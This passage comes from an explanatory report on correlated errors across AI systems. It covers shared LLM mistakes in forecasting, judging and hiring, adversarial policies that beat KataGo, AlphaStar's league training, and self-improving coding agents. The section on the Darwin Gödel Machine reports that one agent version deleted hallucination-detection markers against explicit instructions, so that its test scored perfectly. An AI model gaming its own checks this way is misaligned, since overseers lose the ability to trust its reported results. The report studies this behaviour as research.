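They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so researchers have to decide in advance what the baseline may explain. Someone who combines several models can partly avoid this question, because a vote fails when most of the models are wrong together, whether the cause is shared training data or an input that is hard for every model, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory of redundant software. But the remedy depends on the cause. Adding a model with different training data helps if the data caused the shared error, and probably doesn't if the question is hard.

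In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to predict the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people. Spiro calls the three models "a single oracle with noise". With a correlation of 0.77, averaging three forecasts removes only about 15% of the variance in their errors, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

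But forecasters who predict the same event always share some error, because they are all measured against the same outcome. If three people each give a coin toss a probability close to 50%, their errors are almost identical, even though none of them reasoned badly. Comparing the models with individual people on the same 568 questions would show how much of the 0.77 comes from the models themselves.

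### Models that mark other models' answers

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. Shared errors bias these judgements. The next table illustrates this with an invented test of 100 questions, of which the judge would get 80 right. The judge accepts any answer that matches its own, and it gives the same wrong answer as the other model on 60% of the questions that both get wrong.

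| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it gets right | 60 | 90 |
| Both it and the judge are right | 55 | 80 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 10 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 9 | 6 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 86 |

The judge marks nine of the weaker model's wrong answers as right and rejects five of its right ones. For the stronger model, it accepts six wrong answers and rejects ten right ones. As a result, the measured gap between the models is 22 points, while the real gap is 30. If the judge and the weaker model had chosen their wrong answers at random, they would have agreed on about five wrong answers instead of nine, and the weaker model's score would have been accurate.

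Kim and colleagues found on Helm that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate. Choosing a judge from another company therefore reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The researchers recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers. This check is hardest on questions that people cannot easily answer themselves, which is where a judge would be most useful.

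### Applicants whom every firm rejects

To see how shared errors might affect hiring, Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that all advertised the same job and each interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest.

If 20 firms each interviewed a random 25% of applicants, the probability that all of them would reject a given applicant would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When the firms used different language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If they had all used the same model, they would have interviewed the same people and rejected the other 75%. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview, but still far more than 20 independent decisions would have. Five or six firms that decided independently would also leave about 20% of applicants without an interview,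 since 0.75⁵ is 24% and 0.75⁶ is 18%.

Not all of this exclusion is harmful, because some résumés are a poor match for the job and firms that judged well would all reject them. Choosing at random gives every applicant an independent chance but ignores how well they fit the job.

The simulation also let every firm interview as many people as it liked, so a popular applicant could take up a place at all 20. Real firms have jobs to fill, so they make another offer if their first choice goes elsewhere. In a second simulation, 30 firms with one job each chose among 60 applicants, so about the same number of people got jobs whichever models the firms used. Applicants who got jobs were on average happier with their employers when all the firms used one model.

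A case with two firms shows why. If both firms rank the same applicant first, she chooses the employer she prefers, and the other firm hires the next person on its list, who has a 50% chance of preferring that firm. On average, 75% of the people hired get their preferred employer. If the firms rank different applicants first, each of those applicants gets one offer, and on average only 50% get the employer they prefer.

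Monoculture also reduced the advantage of applying to many firms. People who applied to 30 firms were about seven times as likely to get a job as people who applied to one when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model. This helps people who lack the time to apply widely. But the averages leave out those who get no job, and if firms keep using the same model, the same people may be left without one each time.

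Among the options that used language models, firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model, because the best applicants were less likely to get jobs. This agrees with Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument. But firms did best when each used one of the newest models. These models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of independence. People had rated only 30 of the résumés, for 15 of the jobs, so this is a small test of which applicants were best.

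### Measuring diversity before models fail

A developer who wants models that fail independently could try to identify them before they fail by comparing the meaning of their answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each prompt from every model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between embeddings on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

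Answers to the same prompt from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to randomly chosen prompts. Some phrases were identical. For example, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may therefore offer less variety than its size suggests.

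Answers to different prompts are a weak comparison because they don't share a subject. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that responded to the same prompt with clearly different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8, the main threshold in the original study. The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. In a repeat with 15 newer models, about 80% of the answers compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and neither study measured how much people's answers vary.

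Models can also write similar answers and still fail on different questions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models that give answers with similar meanings also tend to make the same errors. They had 38 models answer the Hivemind prompts and compared the answers by meaning and by compression.

Compression programs shorten a text by exploiting its repeated patterns. If two texts follow similar patterns, compressing them together saves a lot of space. Let C(x) be the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) the compressed size of x and y joined together. The distance between them is

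(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y))

For example, suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 150 bytes, the distance is (150 − 100)/120, or 0.42. If it compresses to 210 bytes, the distance is 0.92.

This distance also depends on which characters each model uses and how often. To remove that effect, Tieman and Markou scrambled the bytes of every answer 20 times and measured the distances between the scrambled versions. They kept only the part of the original distance that the scrambled distances did not predict, which reflects the order of the text. They interpret this as a sign of how differently two models generate text, although it doesn't show what happens inside them.

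They then tested the same models on ten sets of questions with known answers. For each pair, they took all the attempts in which at least one model was wrong and calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They corrected this for chance with

(observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

If the observed share is 30% and the expected share is 20%, the result is 0.125. The expected share accounts for the two models' error rates and for how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answer to each question. This adjustment partly answers Jo and colleagues' objection, but the result still depends on which models are in the study.

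| How the pairs were ranked | Shared error, least diverse pairs | Shared error, most diverse pairs |
|---|---|---|
| By meaning | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| By compression, after the correction | 0.167 | 0.086 |

Pairs of models whose answers differed more in meaning shared about as many errors as other pairs. Pairs that were furthest apart when measured by compression shared about half as many errors as the closest pairs. The link between compression distance and shared errors held on all ten sets of questions after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning, but it was weak. The average correlation was −0.216, which accounts for only about 5% of the remaining differences in how the pairs ranked, so compression distance is a poor guide to how many errors a particular pair will share.

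The result is also only a correlation. Different training data might cause two models both to write differently and to make different errors, in which case changing how a model writes would not make its errors more independent. Tieman and Markou did not test whether groups chosen by this measure perform better. The result also depends on the correction, because without it, pairs that were further apart shared slightly more errors.

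### Training models that err differently

A developer could try to train models that fail independently instead of searching for them. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether a developer can produce several accurate models from one training set that rarely all fail on the same person. They proved that the answer depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is qualified but has an unusual work history, and a model learns to accept such people only if its training data includes at least one. A random set of 3,000 examples contains none about 5% of the time. Every model trained on that set will then probably reject these applicants, so training more models on it is unlikely to help. Reducing this risk to 0.1% takes about 6,900 examples, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 9,200. In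 general, the data needed in the worst cases grows in proportion to ln(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable chance that all the models fail together.

Other errors come from random choices during training, such as the starting weights. Training again on the same data can then give a different answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that this works for methods that are replicable, meaning that if the random choices stay fixed, the method nearly always makes the same prediction after training on a different sample of data. Let q be the chance that one model gets a particular person wrong, and ρ the chance that two samples lead to different predictions about that person. If q is below 50%, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of samples, the chance that all k models are wrong is at most

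(2q + √ρ)^k

If q is 10% and ρ is 1%, all five models fail together at most 0.24% of the time on at least 90% of samples. A very consistent method produces varied models because, when the data hardly affect a prediction, most of the errors must come from the random choices, which are made afresh for each new model.

Replicable methods need a lot of data, and the amount grows roughly in proportion to 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues conclude that a developer who doesn't need replicability for another reason should usually train each model on separate data. Five such models would all be wrong about the same person only 0.001% of the time, but they would need five times as much data as one model.

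If the developer can't collect more data, splitting the existing set can still help. Cohen and colleagues consider problems in which some rule that the models could learn makes no errors. In these problems, the worst-case guarantee on the chance that two models trained on separate halves are both wrong is better than the guarantee on the chance that one model trained on all the data is wrong. This suits an applicant who needs only one firm to say yes. But each model will usually be less accurate than one trained on all the data, so each firm will usually make more mistakes. The results cover only yes-or-no decisions, and Cohen and colleagues leave text generation to future work.

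### What a more independent model costs

Developers who combine models can sometimes reduce errors by using less accurate models whose mistakes are more independent. Suppose that three leading models each err on 10% of inputs and all fail together on 6%, while their other errors are independent. A majority vote fails on about 6.5% of inputs. If the developer replaces two of them with models that each err independently on 15% of inputs, the vote fails on 4.8%. If the replacements each err on 20%, it fails on 7.2%, which is worse than before. Replacing the two models lowers the vote's error rate as long as the replacements each err on less than about 18.6% of inputs.

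This calculation assumes that fully independent models exist, but the leaderboard results suggest they are rare. If the replacements share some errors with each other or with the remaining model, they have to be more accurate than the calculation implies to be worth using. In the programming contests that Nogueira and colleagues studied, no combination of models beat the best single one.

A firm that uses only one model suffers the whole loss in accuracy when it chooses a less accurate one, while much of the benefit goes to others. In the hiring example, suppose both firms use the algorithm and one returns to its own method. Its chance of hiring the outstanding applicant falls from 35% to 32.5%, while its rival's rises from 35% to 52.5%. The rival gains seven times as much as the firm loses, so a payment from the rival could leave both better off. Without such a payment or a rule that requires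 variety, the firm has no reason to give up the algorithm.

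## Game-playing programs trained against themselves

In self-play, a program trains by playing its own current or earlier versions and adjusting itself to win more often. This is efficient because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner and nobody has to collect human games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) states that self-play is also faster than starting from the games of human grandmasters. But the program meets only the situations that its own style of play produces. An opponent that is a copy of the program also shares all of its errors, whereas language models from different companies share only some of theirs.

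### How self-play can go round in circles

Suppose a program is learning rock-paper-scissors and its first version always plays rock. If each new version is the best reply to the previous one, the second always plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Every version beats the one before it, so training seems to be going well, but the fourth version is no better than the first.

Fictitious self-play prevents this by training each version against a mixture of all the earlier ones. In this example, if the program switches moves whenever two replies are equally good, its successive versions play rock once, paper twice, and then scissors, rock and paper three times each in a repeating cycle. The share of each move approaches a third. After 300 versions, an opponent who knows the mixture and plays the best reply can expect to win only one more game in 300 than they lose. This protection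 depends on choosing among the versions at random, because the latest version alone still plays a single move and is easy to beat.

Self-play doesn't cycle through the same strategies in every game. *GARIP* (2026) tested a method that pulls a program towards a running average of its earlier play. The method made programs harder to beat in five of six games. The exception was Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, in which ordinary self-play settled into stable play without it.

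### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

Earlier research had suggested that such circles become rare in real games as players get stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found a clear exception in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group of their opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

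KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program also searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines. During self-play, the network learns to imitate the moves the search chooses and to predict who will win.

The researchers trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. It began by playing at random, and its opponent was a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. At first it would have lost nearly every game against the full program, so it played early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and then the latest version with more and more search.

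The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the protected version.

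The adversary instead gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, the adversary then surrounds the ring, and KataGo misses many chances to save it. KataGo could capture the small group first, as an amateur would. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring.

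With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary beat it in 97% of games. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo.

People can learn the adversary's strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

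The adversary also beat two other superhuman programs without training against them, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win practically none of these games, and the adversary had to predict its opponents' moves using KataGo's network instead of their own. People have since used the trick against several more programs. Years of ordinary play against people had not exposed the weakness either. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it before.

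### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack already under way. Its losses to the original adversary soon became rare. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups.

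The table gives training compute in GPU-days. One GPU-day is the work one graphics processor does in a day. The figure for an adversary includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins | KataGo's training | Adversary's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 21,681 | 2,223 |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 33,482 | 1,865 |
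| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 33,482 | 4,476 |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 41,511 | 3,671 |
| Nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 28,296 | 7,337 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 28,296 | 1,401 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 563 | 2,632 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from capturing one back. This mistake was new, but most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring attack.

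The defences made attacks harder. With 4,096 visits, KataGo lost 97% of games without a defence, 75% after training on attack positions until May 2024, and 59% after the nine rounds. The separate adversary in the sixth row won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits instead of 512. But protecting KataGo with more search takes a lot of computation. At 65,536 visits, KataGo used about 109 times as many visits per move as its opponent.

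Adapting an existing attack can take little compute. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version started from an earlier one and needed 293 more GPU-days, about 0.7% of what KataGo's training had taken. It also did better against that version than the previous adversary had done against the December 2023 version, although KataGo had trained for longer by then. A low win rate for one adversary may therefore mean only that nobody has trained a better one yet.

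After the nine rounds of training, KataGo could beat nearly all the attacks it had seen, but it still lost to new versions of the ring attack. The new rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside them, which makes little difference to a person. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings but not the general rule. The adversaries in its training also had little variety. Each started from the one before, and the first started from the original ring adversary, so they were more like reward models from one pretraining run than nine independent attackers.

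This defence also added about 6,600 GPU-days, or 31%, to the original training. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as teaching KataGo to resist them. The final version lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits. In principle, a Go program can have both robustness and ordinary strength, since no opponent could beat a perfect player. But a program with limited training can lose some of one while gaining the other, as happens with image classifiers trained to resist attack.

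Changing the type of network helped even less. The original ring adversary beat the vision transformer in 2.5% of games without further training, and in 78% after another 409 GPU-days of training. So convolutional networks are not the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program may explore less when its opponent plays and reasons the same way. They also say the cause could be deep learning in general.

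A network that combines the two types may do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one that reduced an adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% and also won more ordinary games than the older design. But Tseng and colleagues say the adversary test used positions from the existing attack, and they found that resisting a known attack is much easier than resisting a new one.

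### A league of opponents for StarCraft

DeepMind designed its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, to meet more varied opponents during training. StarCraft II is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, without seeing everything their opponent does. Each player controls one of three races, which have different units and buildings. Many strategies beat one rival strategy but lose to another, so self-play can easily go round in circles. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained AlphaStar in a league of three kinds of agent:

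- Main agents, one for each race, learn to beat everyone. They are the programs that eventually play against people.
- Main exploiters, also one for each race, play only against the main agents and look for their weaknesses. After an exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league stores a frozen copy and the exploiter starts again.
- League exploiters, two for each race, play against all the stored agents and look for weaknesses that the whole league shares. They also start again from time to time.

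Like the Go adversary, an exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player. Among the almost 900 stored agents of all three races, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents.

The main agents spend 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on stored agents. The other 15% are against past exploiters and earlier main agents that they can no longer beat. When the league chooses among stored agents, it favours the difficult ones. If x is the learner's chance of beating a particular opponent, it chooses that opponent with a probability proportional to

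(1 − x)^p

where a larger p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. Suppose that an agent beats 99 stored opponents 95% of the time and one exploiter 10% of the time. If it chose opponents evenly, it would meet the exploiter in 1% of games. Removing the weakness would raise its average win rate by less than one percentage point, so it would have little incentive to do so. With p = 2, it meets the exploiter in about 77% of games.

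The researchers compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with one race, one map and no exploiters. They rated each agent on a scale where the game's built-in elite program scores 603. The last column measures forgetting.

| Opponents | Rating | Win rate against the hardest earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All earlier versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
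| Earlier versions, favouring hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half hard earlier ones | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong agent that often lost to one of its own earlier versions. Playing all earlier versions equally reduced these losses but wasted many games on opponents the agent already beat. The half-and-half mixture did best on both strength and avoiding these losses, so here a more varied set of opponents did not weaken the agent.

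Adding exploiters improved the results further. The rating rose from 1,540 with main agents alone to 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with league exploiters as well. Each league's best mixture of agents also did better against those of other leagues, scoring 6% without exploiters, 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds.

The full league had 12 agents, and each trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. That comes to 16,896 TPU-days, of which the three main agents used 4,224. The other nine agents therefore quadrupled the computation used for training. They did not increase the computation needed to play, since a finished agent runs on a single consumer graphics processor.

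Much of the variety came from human players. Every agent started by imitating human games, received a penalty for moving too far from human play, and in some games earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human player. In the smaller experiment, an agent trained without human data scored 149. Starting from human play raised the score to 1,020, adding the penalty raised it to 1,400, and adding the strategies raised it to 1,540. The same kind of penalty, a KL penalty, failed to preserve variety in the language-model experiments. It may have worked here because AlphaStar was imitating many different strategies that it was very unlikely to rediscover by chance. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it tries aircraft, and it would need thousands of correct steps to find out that aircraft can be useful.

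AlphaStar reached StarCraft II's highest league with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. But it played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how easily someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. The Go adversary had 2,223 GPU-days to search for weaknesses in a frozen copy of KataGo. AlphaStar's record against people doesn't show that it would survive a similar search, so it doesn't show that league training would have protected KataGo.

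### Weaknesses that no opponent exposes

Other experiments support the idea that varied opponents make a program harder to exploit. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained programs against groups of opponents in two simple environments. New adversaries then needed more training to beat these programs, and larger groups gave more protection. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) explains that if a program adapts too closely to one opponent, another can exploit the resulting weakness. The opponents in that paper, though, differ only because of random choices in their training.

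A program learns to avoid a mistake only if an opponent exploits that mistake during training. Suppose each exploiter has a 1% chance of finding a particular weakness. A pool of 50 independent exploiters will miss it about 61% of the time. If 500 people then attack the finished program, each with the same 1% chance, at least one will almost certainly find it. Exploiters that share a starting point and training method are likely to miss the same weaknesses, so a real pool may do worse than this calculation suggests.

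AlphaStar's exploiters probably missed some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave each exploiter a particular goal and reports that these exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the whole league. The goals direct the search to more places, but someone still has to choose them. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that self-play looks for the most robust solution, not every way to beat a given opponent.

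Ordinary opponents cannot expose some weaknesses. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested programs in poker and other games by letting an adversary remove some of their possible actions. The programs did badly even if they had learned by fictitious self-play, and further training did not restore their performance. Training against a mixture of past opponents offers little preparation for this, because none of them could remove an action. In one family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2-fold in a small version to 4.8-fold in a much larger one.

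An attacker also has the advantage of going last, since developers normally freeze a program before releasing it. *GPT-Red* (2026), which applies self-play to attacks on language models, found that models became more robust when trained against attackers that also kept training than against frozen ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a Go program after release, while its opponents are still looking for a way to beat it. The program would not need to meet every attack in training, but it would have to lose some games before it could learn from them.

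## Self-improving agents that keep many versions of themselves

A self-improving agent is an AI system that changes its own code, training or design and continues from the changed version. It needs a rule for choosing which version to change next.

Always continuing from the best version so far saves the effort of developing weaker ones, but the agent can get stuck. Suppose a coding agent solves 30% of its test problems. It replaces its editing tool, and the score falls to 25% because its instructions still describe the old tool. Rewriting the instructions would raise the score to 45%. A system that continues only from its best version abandons the new tool and may never reach 45%. A system that keeps an archive, a collection of varied versions, can return to the 25% version later.

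### An archive of walking styles

Archives are older than coding agents. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites* (2015), looks for the best solution of each kind instead of a single best solution:

1. Choose some features that describe how a solution behaves, and divide their possible values into a grid. For a walking robot, the features might be how much of the time each leg touches the ground.
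2. Generate some random solutions and test them, recording each one's score and features.
3. Put each solution in the grid cell that matches its features. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever solution scores higher.
4. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its solution and make a small random change to the copy.
5. Test the copy and place it by the same rule. Repeat the last two steps until the computing budget runs out.

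A new solution competes only with the one in its own cell. A slow hopping gait therefore survives alongside a much faster walk unless a better hopping gait turns up, and a later change to the hop may produce a gait better than either. But the grid can take a lot of work to fill. Six features with five values each make 15,625 cells, and a seventh would make 78,125. The designer also has to guess which differences in behaviour will matter.

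In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015), Antoine Cully, Clune and colleagues built a large archive of gaits using a simulation of an undamaged six-legged robot, and then damaged the real robot. The robot tried a gait with a high predicted speed, measured its actual speed, and revised the predictions for similar gaits. It repeated this until no untried gait was predicted to be much faster than the best one it had tried. It usually found a workable gait within minutes, without diagnosing the damage.

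The archive worked because the gaits depended on different legs, so some still worked after one leg broke. Most of the computation took place before the damage, when the robot needed only one of the stored gaits.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing and adds an archive of agent versions.

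The system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. The agent rewrites the program around its language model, including the tools and instructions, but doesn't change the model. Each round has four steps.

The system first picks a parent from the archive. If a parent solves a share a of its test tasks and already has n working children, its weight in the draw is

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

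The first factor gives more weight to versions with high scores, and the second gives more weight to versions that the search has explored less. The table applies the formula to a made-up archive of four versions.

| Version | Tasks solved | Working children | Chance of being the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 4 | 1.9% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 24.0% |
| C | 40% | 0 | 54.0% |
| D | 50% | 4 | 20.1% |

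Here, C is more likely to be chosen because nobody has tried to improve it yet, and even the original has a small chance of being chosen. A system that always continued from its best version would choose D every time.

Next, a second language model reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the copy on ten tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. It tests the most promising versions on a total of 200 tasks. Finally, the system stores every copy that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Only 51.3% of the new versions met these two requirements.

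### What the archive was worth

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and separately on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. They compared it with three simpler systems.

| Method | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
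| Always changes the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always changes the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive, in the last row, hardly improved. But it's a weak baseline because it builds on the latest version, however bad that is. The third row is a better test of whether weaker versions are worth developing, and it shows a benefit of about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap there.

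Keeping many versions helped produce the best SWE-bench agent. Two of its ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a system that always changed its best version would not have built on either of them.

The Polyglot scores in the table exaggerate the improvement, because they come from only 50 tasks and picking the highest scorer from dozens of versions partly selects for luck. On the full benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2% and the best version 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 24.

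Zhang and colleagues also claim that the improvements carry over to other language models. They did on SWE-bench, where the starting agent scored 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the improved one scored 59.5%. On Polyglot, switching to either of two Claude models left the improved agent only 1.2 or 1.3 points ahead of the starting one, so much of what the search found there was probably specific to the model it ran on.

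One SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The version without an archive and the version in which the original agent made every change each cost $10,000. The full system was probably more expensive partly because more of its versions got past the first ten tasks and went on to longer tests. It gained 30 points, compared with 19 for the version in which the original agent made every change.

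Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, or $5.83 per task. If the starting agent and the best version both cost that much to run, they cost about $29 and $12 per solved task, so the search would pay for itself after roughly 1,260 solved tasks. If the best version cost twice as much to run, which is possible because better versions tended to be more expensive, breaking even would take about 3,800. Neither figure applies to someone who can download a human-designed agent, because the best open-source one that the benchmark's organisers had checked performed about as well as the best version.

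### A version that fooled its own test

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to fix a fault in its language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary test run with passing results. To detect this, the researchers had the program add special markers to its records whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the tool use was made up.

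The search ran for 150 rounds and scored each version from 0 to 2. Version 96 reached 1.67 with real improvements, such as deleting imaginary tool use from the output. Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original agent. One of those changes removed the markers from the records, against explicit instructions, so the test had nothing left to detect.

This is overoptimisation of a measured score by a system that can rewrite part of the code used to measure it. The agents cheated even though the researchers had hidden the checking program from them, and they cheated more often when it was visible. The archive helped by preserving version 96 and a record of every change. But version 114 had the higher score, so a person had to read the code to see which version was better.

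### Continuing from the best version can also work

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) uses the cheaper rule of letting only the best version so far make the next change, though that version can read the results of all earlier ones. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent's score rose from 17% to 53% after 14 changes and was 51% after the fifteenth. The run cost about $7,000.

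This appears to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results. Their system that always changes the best version, which they describe as a copy of Robeyns and colleagues' approach, reached only 39.7%. The two studies used the same main language model but different tasks, and Robeyns and colleagues began with a more elaborate agent. Their result shows that an agent can improve a great deal without developing its weaker versions.

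Their scores also varied widely, from 44% to 27% to 53% over three consecutive versions. With 50 tasks, chance alone typically shifts a score near 50% by about 7 points. This is a particular problem for a system that always continues from the top scorer, because a version that scored well by luck can remain the starting point for several rounds. Using 200 tasks would halve the error but take four times as much testing.

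The agent made little progress on hard math and science questions. Its reasoning model already did well on these, and the researchers suspect that the steps the agent added sometimes interrupted the model's reasoning.

Another rule, used by the Huxley-Gödel Machine, pools a version's results with those of all its descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this system as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Suppose version A solves 30 of 60 tasks, but its descendants solve only 30 of 120. Version B solves 24 of 60, and its descendants solve 66 of 120. A scores higher on its own, 50% to 40%, but B has the higher pooled rate, 50% to 33%, so the search is more likely to continue from B. This rule uses weaker versions only when there is some evidence that their descendants perform well.

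### Archives that add little variety

Keeping old versions doesn't guarantee that a system learns from them. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) studied a language model that repeatedly designs agents to answer questions. The model designs other agents rather than itself, but as with self-improving agents, something has to determine which earlier versions it builds on. The researchers varied which earlier designs they gave the model, and averaged the results over four sets of questions and three runs.

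| Designs shown | Best design, training questions | Same design, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier designs | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| The seven best so far | 60.3 | 55.2 |
| Only the seven it started with | 60.0 | 55.9 |

The best of the starting designs scored 49.0 on the new questions. Showing the model only the best seven designs, which El and colleagues call the evolutionary approach, beat showing it all of them. But ignoring all the new designs worked just as well, so the model had learned very little from its own earlier work. With three runs, the 0.7-point difference between the last two rows is too small to be meaningful.

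The designs also tended to succeed on the same questions, more so with the evolutionary approach than when the model saw only the starting designs. Showing it only the starting designs also produced the group whose members could, between them, answer the most questions. An archive of agents that differ in their code but fail on the same questions offers little protection, like the redundant programs that shared a geometry mistake. MAP-Elites avoids some of this by sorting solutions by behaviour. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead favours versions with few children, which spreads the search across the archive but doesn't check whether the versions behave differently.

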